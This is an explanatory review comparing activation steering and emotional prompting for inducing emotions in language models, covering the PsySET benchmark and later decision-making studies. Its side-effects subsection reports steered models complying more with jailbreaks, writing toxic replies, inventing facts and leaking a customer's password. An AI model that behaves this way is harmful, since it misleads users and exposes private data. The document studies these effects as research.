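# Activation steering and emotional prompting as ways to induce affect in language models

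## Two ways to induce an emotional state, and what a comparison can show

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Its output can sound angry, frightened or cheerful, and there are two main ways to control this, which is often useful to people who build tutors, companions and game characters, or who use models as stand-ins for human survey respondents. Emotional prompting adds text to the prompt, such as an instruction that the model is afraid, a sad story, or a remark about the user's bad day. Activation steering adds a fixed vector that researchers have linked to an emotion to the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing the prompt. An emotion is "induced" when the output, or the computation behind it, has moved toward what usually goes with that emotion, whether or not the model feels anything.

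An instruction to be angry and an anger vector can both make a model write angry prose. It is less clear whether they also lead to the same choices in a gamble or the same refusals. This matters because users of a commercial model can enter text but cannot access its internals, so a steering experiment is relevant to them only if text can produce a similar effect.

### Hidden states and emotion vectors

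A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first adds information from earlier tokens to a token's state, a step called attention, and then adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's state to compute a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

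One can treat a hidden state as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many properties of text correspond, roughly, to directions in that space, and an emotion vector is the direction for an emotion. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tested two ways to find it. The mean-difference method runs the model on emotional examples and on neutral ones, records the hidden states at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

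v = (mean hidden state, emotional examples) − (mean hidden state, neutral examples)

The alternative is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from a hidden state whether the text expresses the emotion. A probe multiplies each entry of the state by a weight and adds up the results, and those weights can serve as v. Neither construction came out consistently ahead. To steer, the experimenter adds the vector to the hidden states while the model runs:

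h′ = h + β v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so v/‖v‖ has length one, and the steering strength β is the distance the state moves. The new state then goes through the remaining layers as usual.

A value of β means little outside the experiment it comes from. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found effective strengths of about 1 to 8 when they steered a few layers and about 0.2 to 0.8 when they steered all of them. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the effect of a given strength depends strongly on the number of layers. Some researchers don't divide by ‖v‖. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), for instance, the strength multiplies a vector whose length depends on the examples used to compute it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, scale the added vector to the size of the hidden state,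 because a vector large enough to make generation unstable on one task may have almost no effect on another.

The examples also determine what the vector contains besides emotion. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) built a gratitude vector from 506 texts by human participants, about half of them on a time the writer felt grateful and the rest on the writer's morning routine. A probe separated the two groups without error at every layer Fan tried, but a classifier based only on which words occurred also separated them without error. Texts about a favour and texts about getting up differ in topic as well as feeling, and Fan's averages also included the wording of the two instructions. Fan kept this mixture on purpose, because the psychological exercise that steering might replace mixes the same things. The mixture is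 a problem for anyone who wants a vector for the feeling alone, and *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reduces it by using pairs of texts that match in content but differ in affect.

### Whose emotion the text describes

Emotional prompts come in three kinds. One is role assignment, which tells the model that it has the emotion, usually in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation. Sun and colleagues give the example "You are happy today." Banayeeanzade and colleagues add words such as "slightly" or "intensely" to set how strong the emotion is, and some versions of their prompts also include sample texts that show the emotion.

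A vignette is a short story or scenario, and the emotion in it belongs to a character unless the experimenter attributes it to the model. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* They have the model write a scene that would evoke an emotion such as anger, without naming the emotion, and then insert the scene into the conversation as the model's own statement about itself. This framing also reduces replies that a language model has no emotions. In Fan's experiment, the character is a simulated survey respondent. The model receives a profile of about 2,000 words and writes, as that person, about an occasion for gratitude.

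An emotional remark describes the user, and the model may take account of the feeling without adopting it. For example, a user might mention having just lost a job and then ask for help with a spreadsheet. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) traces emotion words through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and finds that they received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the user's other words. Even so, alignment with the user's emotion fell from message to reply in 77% of examples, with the largest shifts for the categories "angry" and "furious".

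The emotion in a user's prompt can complicate attempts to verify an induced emotion by looking inside the model. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the prompt's emotion remains detectable in the hidden states for hundreds of generated tokens, so a probe that finds anger halfway through a reply may be detecting the user's anger. Emotion vectors have the same ambiguity. A vector made from angry comments represents text in which somebody is angry, so an experimenter has to test whether adding it makes the model write in anger or write as if to an angry person.

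### How the two routes differ inside the model

Attention compares the current token with each earlier one, assigns weights, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens hold. Added text puts new entries into this average, whereas steering changes existing ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that some shift in a single existing token's representation can give an attention component exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have given. This holds if the rest of the context stays fixed and the model's weights satisfy a certain condition.

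That displacement depends on the state of the token attending to the context, which changes as the reply goes on. The same displacement still matches the prompt's effect for a certain family of states, and outside that family the error is at most proportional to the state's distance from it. Longer prompts can add constraints that shrink the family, and in Zhu and Zhu's measurements the match generally became less accurate with more prompt tokens. The equivalence therefore holds only locally, and only for a displacement computed for the particular prompt and state. Emotion vectors come from averaging, which isn't designed to find such a displacement.

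Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same reply through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the hidden states to measure the size and direction of the shift the prompt caused at each token. A constant vector could replace the prompt's accumulated effect at a layer if this shift always had the same direction and size. But when they prompted Llama-3.2-3B toward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the shift was large on some tokens and close to zero on others.

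Suppose, as a toy example, that a hidden state has only two entries and that an emotion probe measures the first. A prompt about fear moves the state by (3, 4), and the fear vector is (1, 0). An experimenter raises the steering strength β until the probe gives the same reading for both methods. This happens at β = 3, where steering moves the state by (3, 0). The squared length of the prompt's displacement is 3² + 4² = 25, of which steering reproduces 9, or 36%. The missing part, (0, 4), might represent the topic of a story, the presence of an instruction, or an estimate of what the user wants. The probe does not measure it, but the model's decisions may depend on it. If the model's caution follows the sum of the two entries, the prompt raises it by 7 and steering by 3. Raising β to 7 would equalise the caution, but steering would then raise the probe reading by 7, compared with 3 for the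 prompt.

A prompt can also shift tokens at different positions by different amounts, which a constant β cannot match. Suppose the same prompt moves a second token by (1, 0). A constant β of 2 then gives the correct average shift along the fear axis but the wrong shift at both tokens.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, make the stronger claim that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered state. There are only countably many possible prompts, so the states that text can reach are scattered points in a continuous space, and a steered state almost surely falls between them. They rightly warn that success with steering does not demonstrate a weakness to prompts. But the theorem is a poor measure of how far apart the two methods are. It builds on a result that any two different prompts also produce different hidden states, and two ways of writing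 "I am furious" can still get much the same reply. The searches that Mishra and colleagues ran on three open models are better evidence, because neither an inversion algorithm nor long prefixes of examples produced states that came close to the steered ones.

Unlike a vector, text also stays in the context, where a model that writes out its reasoning before answering can refer to it, and it can supply facts. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering a Llama model scored 90.8 on personality traits and prompting it scored 87.9, but on imitating public figures steering scored only 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Like the public-figure task, a vignette about a dismissal involves particular facts, because it introduces an employer, a cause and perhaps a grievance along with the sadness.

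Steering and prompting become harder to distinguish over a long reply. If a steered model writes an angry first sentence, that sentence stays in its context, so the rest of the reply is partly a response to emotional text. Experiments that measure a one-token answer therefore separate the two methods better than experiments that measure an essay.

### Three hypotheses

On the shared-variable hypothesis, the model has an internal quantity for fear, text and vectors both move it, and behaviour follows from it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give this idea a precise form, although for personas and not for emotions. They treat the quantity as a degree of belief that some concept applies. Examples in the context count as evidence, steering changes the prior, and the contributions add up in log-odds,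 the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

In the formula, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the context, and b is the model's initial leaning; a, γ and α are constants that the researchers fit to the data. An answer with a probability of 12% has log-odds of about −2. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability to 50%, and adding another 2 raises it to 88%, whether the increase comes from steering or from examples in the context. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula predicted answers at steering strengths left out of the fit with an average correlation of 0.98 across five datasets.

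The datasets covered traits such as narcissism and moral nihilism, with yes-or-no answers, and the context held up to 128 question-and-answer examples, not affective text. The fit also does not require a common cause, because two unrelated influences can add up in the log-odds of a single answer. Better evidence of a common cause would be agreement between the two methods on a second kind of behaviour without a new fit.

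The inference hypothesis is that a model prompted with the words "you are afraid" treats them as a request, infers how a frightened agent should act, and complies, much as an actor would. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a thinking trace in which the model concludes that a gamble is the better bet, then turns it down because the user wants fear. Steering with a vector adds no sentence like "you are afraid" to the context for the model to reason from.

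The shifted-word hypothesis, the most deflationary, holds that emotional words become more likely and everything else follows from that. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives such an effect in a simplified model, where steering at strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM). M is positive for tokens typical of the concept and negative for tokens typical of its absence. If M is 1 for "furious" and −1 for "fine", steering at strength 1 multiplies the odds of "furious" over "fine" by e², about 7.4.

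Evidence from real networks is mixed and comes from work on reasoning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that steering at most of a Llama model's layers produces a similar bias over the output vocabulary. But *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes vectors that make a model go back and reconsider its steps without pointing toward the words that usually introduce this, such as "Wait". Vectors from later layers did point toward those words and worked less well.

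| Hypothesis | Prediction once both methods give the same measured emotion | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable | Decisions and refusals shift by the same amount | Unequal decisions that persist after correction for the non-emotional effects of the text and of the injection |
| Inference | Text moves behaviour toward the stereotype of the emotion, and thinking traces cite the instruction; steering may do neither | An equally large effect from text that names no emotion and implies no request |
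| Shifted words | Tone changes; choices between neutral labels such as A and B change only after emotional wording | A changed choice with no emotional wording before it |

More than one of the hypotheses can be true at once. An emotional prompt might work through inference and a steering vector through word probabilities, yet both could produce equally fearful prose.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

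Steering strengths and adverbs in prompts have no common unit, so a comparison needs a manipulation check, a separate measurement of how much emotion each method induced. In Fan, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the same questions for the same 100 simulated respondents, either after writing about an event or under steering without the writing. On a seven-point gratitude scale, the writing gave 4.85. Steering gave 3.97 at β = 1.8, 4.55 at β = 2.5 and 5.72 at β = 3.2, so the two methods match at about β = 2.7. A test at only one strength could therefore have made steering look either weaker or stronger than the writing.

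Matching steering to writing on gratitude did not make them match on the other measures. At β = 2.5, still too weak to match writing on gratitude, steering already produced a score of 4.48 on a related scale for elevation (the uplift people report on seeing others' goodness), compared with 3.70 after writing. With a vector for lack of control, even the weakest strength Fan tested had a larger effect than writing, so none of them matched it.

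If a prompt names the emotion, a model can pass a self-report check by repeating the label. Ho and colleagues avoid this by using scenes that don't name the emotion and asking for ratings of valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. Across six models the ratings fell in roughly the expected regions, although those from Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini did not separate anger from sadness. Since the model rates the affect that the scene expresses, a good score may show only that it can read the scene. The ratings are still useful because Ho and colleagues found no significant average effect of emotion on a gambling task, and without them, one possible explanation would be that the scenes failed to convey any emotion.

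Each method also needs its own control. The control for steering is a random vector of the same magnitude, added at the same layers, because any large change to the activations disturbs the computation. The control for emotional text is a neutral passage of similar length and form. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compares a distressed user with a cold one and a neutral one, and includes an audit to confirm that the task details were identical in all three versions.

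In Fan's data, respondents who wrote about losing control scored 2.64 on a fatigue scale, those who wrote about being in control scored 2.21, and those with no writing task and no vector scored 2.65. Compared with writing about being in control, skipping the writing task raised reported fatigue about as much as writing about losing control did, perhaps because some questions referred to an event that the model had never described. A comparison of the two methods therefore needs to keep the prompt length, questions and answer format the same, and Fan's two methods did not fully share these.

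The output must also remain usable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discard any method whose text scores below 4 out of 5 for quality, because they treat incoherence as a failure of the method, not an emotional effect. The point at which text breaks down can differ by emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering toward joy left the text fluent, while steering toward anger produced garbled profanity. Milder damage biases the sample by removing some respondents from it. At β = 3.9, only 72 of Fan's 100 gratitude respondents gave answers that could be analyzed, so the averages at that strength describe only those 72.

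## Emotional tone and self-report: the PsySET benchmark

The PsySET benchmark directly compares emotional prompting and activation steering on the same models and tasks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues released it in October 2025, and the final version appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. It covers eight emotions (anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, pride, sadness and surprise) and four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B). It also includes fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training, and a separate set of personality tests.

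### Six tasks and three scores

Psychologists who induce a mood in people usually ask them how they feel, and may also look for indirect signs in what they remember or how they interpret an ambiguous situation. PsySET adapts both kinds of check for language models.

In the multiple-choice self-report, the model must pick the one emotion that best describes its current state. The nine options are the eight emotions and "neutral", and the experimenters vary their order. The score is the percentage of picks that match the intended emotion. Random guessing would score about 11%.

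Three tasks call for free text. In one, the model describes its mood, usually in answer to a question about how it would feel if it were human. In another, it makes up a memory of something that moved it. In the third, it continues an ambiguous scene, such as a text message arriving from an unknown number late at night. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each reply and gives it one of the nine labels. The tone score is the share of replies that get the intended label. Because one task asks about the model's own mood, the score isn't purely a measure of style.

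The last two tasks use single words. In one, the model fills the gap in a fragment such as "_emon", which could become "demon" or "lemon". In the other, it sees a long list of pleasant and unpleasant words and selects ten. The original version of that task tests people's memory, but a model has the whole list in its context, so here it tests which words the model prefers. A published lexicon rates each word for valence, arousal and dominance (how much control it suggests), and the score is the distance between these ratings and the typical ratings for the target emotion:

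distance = √((v − v\*)² + (a − a\*)² + (d − d\*)²)

Here v, a and d are the word's ratings, and the starred values are the emotion's ratings. A smaller distance means the model's words fit the emotion better.

### Results for Llama-3.1-8B

The zero-shot prompt only assigns a role, for example "Pretend that you are a human experiencing anger right now." The few-shot prompt adds five statements typical of the emotion, such as one about clenching one's jaw. The steering vectors come mainly from two collections of text. GoEmotions consists of Reddit comments that people have labelled by emotion. EmoTranslate, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues created, pairs everyday neutral sentences with emotional versions of them. A vector can be computed from the hidden state at the last token of each example or from the average over all the example's tokens.

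| Method | Strength | Tone | Self-report | Word distance | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Zero-shot prompt | no adverb | 74.6% | 100% | 0.59 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Few-shot prompt | no adverb | 84.6% | 100% | 0.50 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Few-shot prompt | "intense" | 87.3% | 100% | 0.51 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| All layers, EmoTranslate, last token | 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 0.58 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
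| All layers, EmoTranslate, last token | 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 0.56 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All layers, GoEmotions, all tokens | 0.55 | 69.9% | 74.8% | 0.57 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Layers 16 and 17, GoEmotions, all tokens | 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 0.58 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Layers 16 and 17, GoEmotions, all tokens | 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 0.57 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

At the best setting that still produces readable text, injection does about as well as the one-sentence instruction on both tone and self-report, with somewhat lower fluency. Few-shot prompting, which puts five example statements in the prompt, scores another ten points higher on tone. Injection exceeds few-shot prompting on tone at strength 0.80, but by then the text is largely unreadable.

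The few-shot prompt also has the smallest word distance. This may reflect the vocabulary of its examples, since zero-shot prompting does slightly worse than injection. On Llama-3.1-70B the few-shot advantage disappears, with distances of 0.60 or 0.61 for nearly every prompt and every injection that produced a strong tone. Banayeeanzade and colleagues give no distance for the unsteered model, so it is hard to tell how much any method changed the model's choice of words.

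Small differences in tone between methods also call for caution. Each collection labels only some of the eight emotions, so averages for different vectors may cover different emotions. The gap between few-shot prompting and injection at layers 16 and 17 is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the test uses only three random seeds. The seeds change the examples and the vectors but not the questions, so the test gives little evidence about whether the ranking would hold on other tasks.

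The ranking may also depend on what the experimenter wants to induce. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) reports that mean-difference vectors outperformed prompting in 11 of 14 models on open-ended tests of personality. Blas and Ferrara had previously worked on PsySET.

### Why tone and self-report come apart

The most informative result in PsySET is that steering can nearly match prompting on emotional tone while failing on self-report. Adding EmoTranslate vectors at every layer with a strength of 0.55 gives a tone score of 72.7%, compared with 74.6% for a zero-shot prompt. Yet the steered model picks the intended emotion from a list only 1.7% of the time, while the prompted model always picks it. The injection might have produced a different state from the prompt or damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The vectors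 or layers might also have been a bad choice.

Damage is the least convincing of these explanations. The steered text scores 4.5 out of 5 for fluency, which is close to normal. Applying GoEmotions vectors at every layer reduces fluency to 1.6, which makes the text barely readable, yet the model still picks the intended emotion 74.8% of the time. Random answers would also be right about 11% of the time, well above the observed 1.7%. The model therefore seems to have favoured some other answer, and a count of its wrong answers would show which one.

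One published reply makes "neutral" a plausible candidate. A model with an anger vector at all layers was asked what would best describe its mood if it could feel emotions. It said that it was a language model without feelings, but that if it had any it would be furious. A judge can reasonably label that reply as angry. But the multiple-choice question leaves out the "if", so a model that still describes itself as an unfeeling assistant could answer "neutral". With the vector at layers 16 and 17, the model answered the same open question by apologising for having lost its temper.

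The two injections use different texts and tokens as well as different layers, so the contrast between 1.7% and 98.6% does not show that the choice of layer alone explains the result. Supplementary runs separate these factors, but they use another model as judge, so their figures differ slightly from the main results.

| Source of the vector | All layers, strength 0.55: tone / self-report | Layers 16 and 17, strength 5: tone / self-report |
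|---|---|---|
| EmoTranslate, last token | 72.9% / 1.2% | 72.7% / 20.0% |
| EmoTranslate, all tokens | 74.2% / 28.8% | 83.4% / 12.5% |
| GoEmotions, last token | 47.1% / 10.0% | 58.0% / 51.4% |
| GoEmotions, all tokens | 68.5% / 74.3% | 73.2% / 98.6% |

The source of the steering vector seems to affect self-report more than the injection layer does. Across the four kinds of vector, injecting at layers 16 and 17 instead of at all layers raises self-report by an average of 17 points, while using GoEmotions instead of EmoTranslate raises it by 43. For the EmoTranslate last-token vectors, injecting at only those two layers leaves tone unchanged and raises self-report only to 20%. In a sweep over the network, injection at many layers between 8 and 17 gave a strong emotional tone, but only layers 16 and 17 also gave good self-reports.

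An instruction in the GoEmotions examples helps to explain this. Before each Reddit comment, Banayeeanzade and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a human experiencing the emotion. Averaging over all tokens includes the hidden states of that instruction. When they left it out, self-report at layers 16 and 17 fell from 98.6% to 5.7%, and tone fell from 73.2% to 45.5%. The vector that comes closest to prompting on self-report therefore partly encodes an instruction to play a role.

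The instruction isn't sufficient, though. Vectors from CARER, a collection of social media posts, include a similar instruction, but their self-report rates are 2% or less. CARER vectors separate each emotion from other emotions, whereas the successful GoEmotions vectors separate it from neutral text. When GoEmotions vectors separate the emotions from one another, tone rises to 91.7% and self-report falls to 35.7%. A vector that distinguishes anger from fear and joy doesn't necessarily move the model away from "neutral", one of the listed answers.

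EmoTranslate partly fits this account. Its last-token vectors give 20.0% self-report at the middle layers, and contrasting them with neutral text raises this to 63.8% but weakens the tone. However, the same contrast lowers self-report from 12.5% to zero for the all-token vectors, which the account doesn't explain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the contrast as the default for EmoTranslate but list it separately in their results, so the vectors behind the 1.7% apparently lacked it.

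The simplest form of the shared-variable hypothesis, in which tone and self-report reflect one state rather than two, predicts that an injection with a stronger tone also produces at least as many matching self-reports. Two injections in PsySET show the opposite. GoEmotions at layers 16 and 17 with strength 3 gives 50.3% tone and 85.7% self-report, while EmoTranslate at all layers gives 72.7% tone and 1.7% self-report. A single shared variable can't produce that pattern unless the vectors have other effects that interfere with one of the measures.

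Separate representations of how a text should sound and how the model should describe itself can explain this gap between tone and self-report, without two emotional states. The model has to keep the two separate when it writes an angry character's lines. Fine-tuning produces a similar gap without any injection. After training on emotional sentences from EmoTranslate, with the instructions removed, Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.5% on tone but only 46.7% on self-report, and its fluency was 4.8.

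The perfect self-report scores for prompting are also weaker evidence than they look, since the model can repeat the label in the prompt. Even when the instruction says that it is experiencing "very little" of the emotion, the model picks that emotion 100% of the time, although "neutral" would arguably be a better answer. With a different few-shot prompt, which asks the model to simulate the language and tone of someone feeling very little of the emotion, it picks the emotion 26.2% of the time.

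Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in the benchmark on which injection at the middle layers nearly matches prompting on self-report while the text stays fluent. On the other three models, prompting gave 100% self-report. On Llama-3.1-70B, GoEmotions vectors at layers 32 and 33 with strength 6 gave 74.6% tone, the same score as the zero-shot prompt, but only 14.3% self-report. At strength 9, self-report reached 58.6%, but fluency fell to 2.5. The best self-report scores for injection at the middle layers were 77.1% on Qwen3-4B, with a fluency of 2.7, and 61.4% on Gemma3-4B, with a fluency of 2.6. The judge in these tests was stricter about fluency, but unsteered text still scored at least 4.5.

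### Control of intensity

Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that prompts are effective but offer limited control over intensity, while steering vectors allow finer control. With zero-shot prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, the tone score rises from 59.6% for "very little" to 79.9% for "very intense". Few-shot prompts start higher and change less, from 76.6% to 86.9%, and the strongest wording scores slightly lower than "intense".

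The wording of the rest of the prompt greatly affects this range. When the few-shot prompt asks for the language and tone of someone with the emotion, tone is 24.4% with "very little", 66.0% with "little" and 84.6% with no adverb. The two stronger adverbs add less than two points. Adverbs can weaken an emotion considerably, at least in some prompts, but they do little to strengthen one that the examples already express.

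The steering strength can take any value, and its effect is more gradual. In one example, the model continues a story in which Carlos notices Dana whispering. With a sadness vector at strength 2, Carlos feels uneasy and wonders whether he is being left out. At 3.5 he feels sad and lonely. At 5 the sadness is stronger, but the same thought ends with "made him feel like I'm all alone", which switches from Carlos's feelings to the narrator's and no longer makes grammatical sense.

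The tone score is a crude measure of intensity, because a mildly irritated reply and a furious one count equally if both are labeled "anger". Comparing pairs of texts directly is a better test. Five PsySET researchers each judged 200 pairs, and for intensity they compared texts that the same method had produced at different settings. They consistently judged the emotion to be stronger at higher steering strengths, and steering increased it more reliably than stronger adverbs in the prompt did. The raters agreed moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), and researchers who know the methods are not ideal judges.

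To get this finer control, experimenters also have to calibrate the steering strength for each model. With injection at two middle layers, the useful strengths were about 3 to 9 for Llama-3.1-70B, 20 to 40 for Qwen3-4B and 1,000 to 1,800 for Gemma3-4B. They can use the word "slightly" in a prompt for any of these models, though it may not have the same effect on each.

### Whether readers perceive the emotion

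A language model assigned most of the tone scores in PsySET. The five researchers ranked the methods in a similar order, with few-shot prompting ahead of injection at layers 16 and 17, but they saw smaller differences between methods than GPT-4o did. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* provides a larger check with outside readers, but it didn't test emotional prompts. It can therefore confirm that people can notice the effect of steering, but it can't show whether they would find prompted text more or less emotional than steered text.

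The study recruited 190 native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotion in text. A variant of Llama-3-8B answered 19 neutral requests, such as one to comment on a customer's review of a business. It answered each request 48 times, once for each combination of six emotion vectors and eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, with the vector applied to all its layers. Each participant read all 48 answers to one request and rated each answer from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility.

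Readers noticed the steering for five of the six emotions. Between the unsteered text and the highest strength, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and for fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10 and sadness from 1.35 to 3.54. Joy was at 2.57 in the unsteered text, which fits the cheerful manner of many assistants, and peaked at 4.63 before declining at the highest strength. Surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18. Comprehensibility began to drop above a strength of about 0.15, so the texts rated highest for disgust and fear were also harder to understand.

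Steering toward anger also raised the readers' ratings for disgust and sadness, and steering toward fear raised their ratings for sadness. An automatic emotion classifier mostly detected only the target emotion, but it tended to score anger as disgust. PsySET gives each reply exactly one label, so when the target is anger, a reply that expresses both anger and disgust counts as a failure if the judge labels it disgust. The tone score may therefore understate the effect of both vectors and prompts for unpleasant emotions that resemble each other.

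Individual readers disagreed a good deal. For the five emotions that steering could induce, a single reader's ratings had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect consistency, while the average of ten readers had a reliability of 0.71 to 0.87. Steered emotion is therefore clear to a group, but any one user of a steered tutor or companion might see more or less of it than the designer intended.

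### Side effects on toxicity, truthfulness, privacy and bias

Banayeeanzade and colleagues checked the emotional versions of Llama-3.1-8B for unwanted effects with TrustLLM, an existing collection of tests of safety, truthfulness, fairness, privacy and ethics.

Injected anger makes the model's language more toxic. PsySET measures this in replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, because the model would rarely write anything toxic without them. In one example, a request for help with a false identity, the reply had a toxicity score of 0.91 with anger, 0.41 without steering and 0.39 with joy. Injected joy makes the model comply with jailbreaks more often, although its replies are less toxic.

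**Truthfulness.** Injected emotion makes the model worse at correcting false statements in a question. One question assumes that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak developed Google. The angry model rejected this, but then said one of Google's founders was "Larry Mullen" and declined to name the other, whom it called an idiot. Another question wrongly credits Apple with the first smartphone, and the joyful model answered with a Motorola phone that doesn't exist.

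**Privacy.** Joy lowers the model's awareness that information is private, while anger raises it modestly and makes leaks less likely. When an outsider asked a model playing a database manager for a customer's phone password, the unsteered and joyful models both gave it out, but the angry model refused and swore at the person.

**Bias.** Joy makes the model more likely to agree with stereotypes and to state preferences on test questions where it should stay neutral. Anger has little effect, which surprised Banayeeanzade and colleagues because anger increases prejudice in some experiments on people.

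These effects are from injecting vectors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues highlight that with prompting, too, joy weakens resistance to jailbreaks and emotion leads to worse choices in moral dilemmas. They don't describe any measure on which a prompt and a vector for the same emotion had opposite effects. But they say the effect on fairness depends on the combination of method and emotion, so the results for injected joy and bias may not carry over to a joyful prompt.

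Some of the apparent harm comes from the scoring. Several tests require a plain "yes" or "no", and a script can misread an answer that contains an outburst. Other tests use a language model as judge, which can also misread emotional answers. For example, one question suggested that people from Berlin commit more crimes than others. The joyful answer dwelt on the happiness after the fall of the Wall, and the judge marked it as a failure, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues thought it implicitly recognised the misconception. Both prompting and steering can produce such answers, so if the two methods agree on a TrustLLM score, it might only be because both made the text harder to grade.

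These tests use the unsteered model as the baseline, but a random vector of the same size might have caused some of the same failures. That explanation fits the privacy results less well, because joy and anger moved the scores in opposite directions. Still, the improvement under anger may not reflect better judgment about privacy. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that angry replies are just shorter and closer to refusals. The angry model also judged harmless acts harshly. For example, it said a roommate was wrong to open a juice box while the narrator slept in another room.

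## Gambles, bargaining and moral judgment under induced emotion

A model that sounds frightened doesn't necessarily make cautious choices, so its decisions have to be tested separately. Tak and colleagues, who include several of the PsySET researchers, did this in January 2026. They applied emotional prompts and emotion vectors to the same models and tasks, so the two methods can be compared directly. The tasks come from psychology experiments on incidental emotion, meaning emotion whose cause is unrelated to the decision. For example, a person might watch a sad film and then name a price for a mug.

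The main results are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, run in thinking mode, where it writes a thinking trace before each answer. Tak and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, two sizes of Llama-3.1, and two versions of Olmo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Only one of the Olmo versions writes thinking traces.

### Prompts, vectors and strengths

Most of the emotional prompts are few-shot prompts like those in PsySET. The sample statements for fear describe feeling unsafe, worrying that bad things will happen, not knowing what to expect, wanting to hide, and assuming the worst. Those for anger describe being upset and tense, finding everything annoying, and wanting to yell. The main comparison uses medium intensity.

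Tak and colleagues derived their steering vectors from a probe trained to separate emotional GoEmotions comments from neutral ones. They injected the vectors at layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-4B into every token the model generated, in both the thinking trace and the answer, with a strength of 35 in the main comparison. Qwen3-8B needed strengths of 80 to 100 at the same layers, and the thinking version of Olmo3-7B needed 8 to 10 at layers 18 and 19. All the models chose the most probable token at each step, so repeating a question would give the same answer, and the variation in the results comes from differences between questions and their wording.

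A medium prompt and an injection strength of 35 may not induce equal amounts of emotion. Tak and colleagues read sample traces to check that the manipulation worked, but they did not use a numerical measure to match the two methods. In PsySET, prompts also induced emotion more effectively than injection, as measured by this model's self-reports, so they were probably the stronger treatment here.

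The fear prompt also mentions worst cases and not knowing what to expect, which gives the model something close to a belief about its chances in a gamble. The model could turn the gamble down because of that belief, without any general change in how it weighs risk.

### A sure amount or a gamble

Suppose a model can have $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average (0.10 × $100), which is $5 more than the sure amount. For a chance p of winning a prize G, and a sure amount S, the difference in expected value is

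ΔEV = pG − S

A model that maximizes its average winnings gambles whenever ΔEV is positive. The options in the test are closer in value than those in this example. The sure amount is $10, $20, $50 or $100, the chance of winning is between 30% and 70%, and the gamble's expected value is within 15% of the sure amount. One such choice would be between $20 for certain and a 40% chance of $55, where ΔEV is $2.

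Tak and colleagues plot how often the model gambles against ΔEV and fit a curve. A logistic curve shows two ways in which an emotion could change the choices:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·ΔEV))

Here a is the model's general willingness to gamble and b is its sensitivity to the payoff. The table applies invented values to the example with a sure $5.

| Invented model | a | b | 10% chance of $100 (ΔEV = +$5) | 10% chance of $200 (ΔEV = +$15) |
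|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.5 | gambles 92% of the time | over 99% |
| Cautious | −1.5 | 0.5 | 73% | over 99% |
| Refusing | −6 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 1% |

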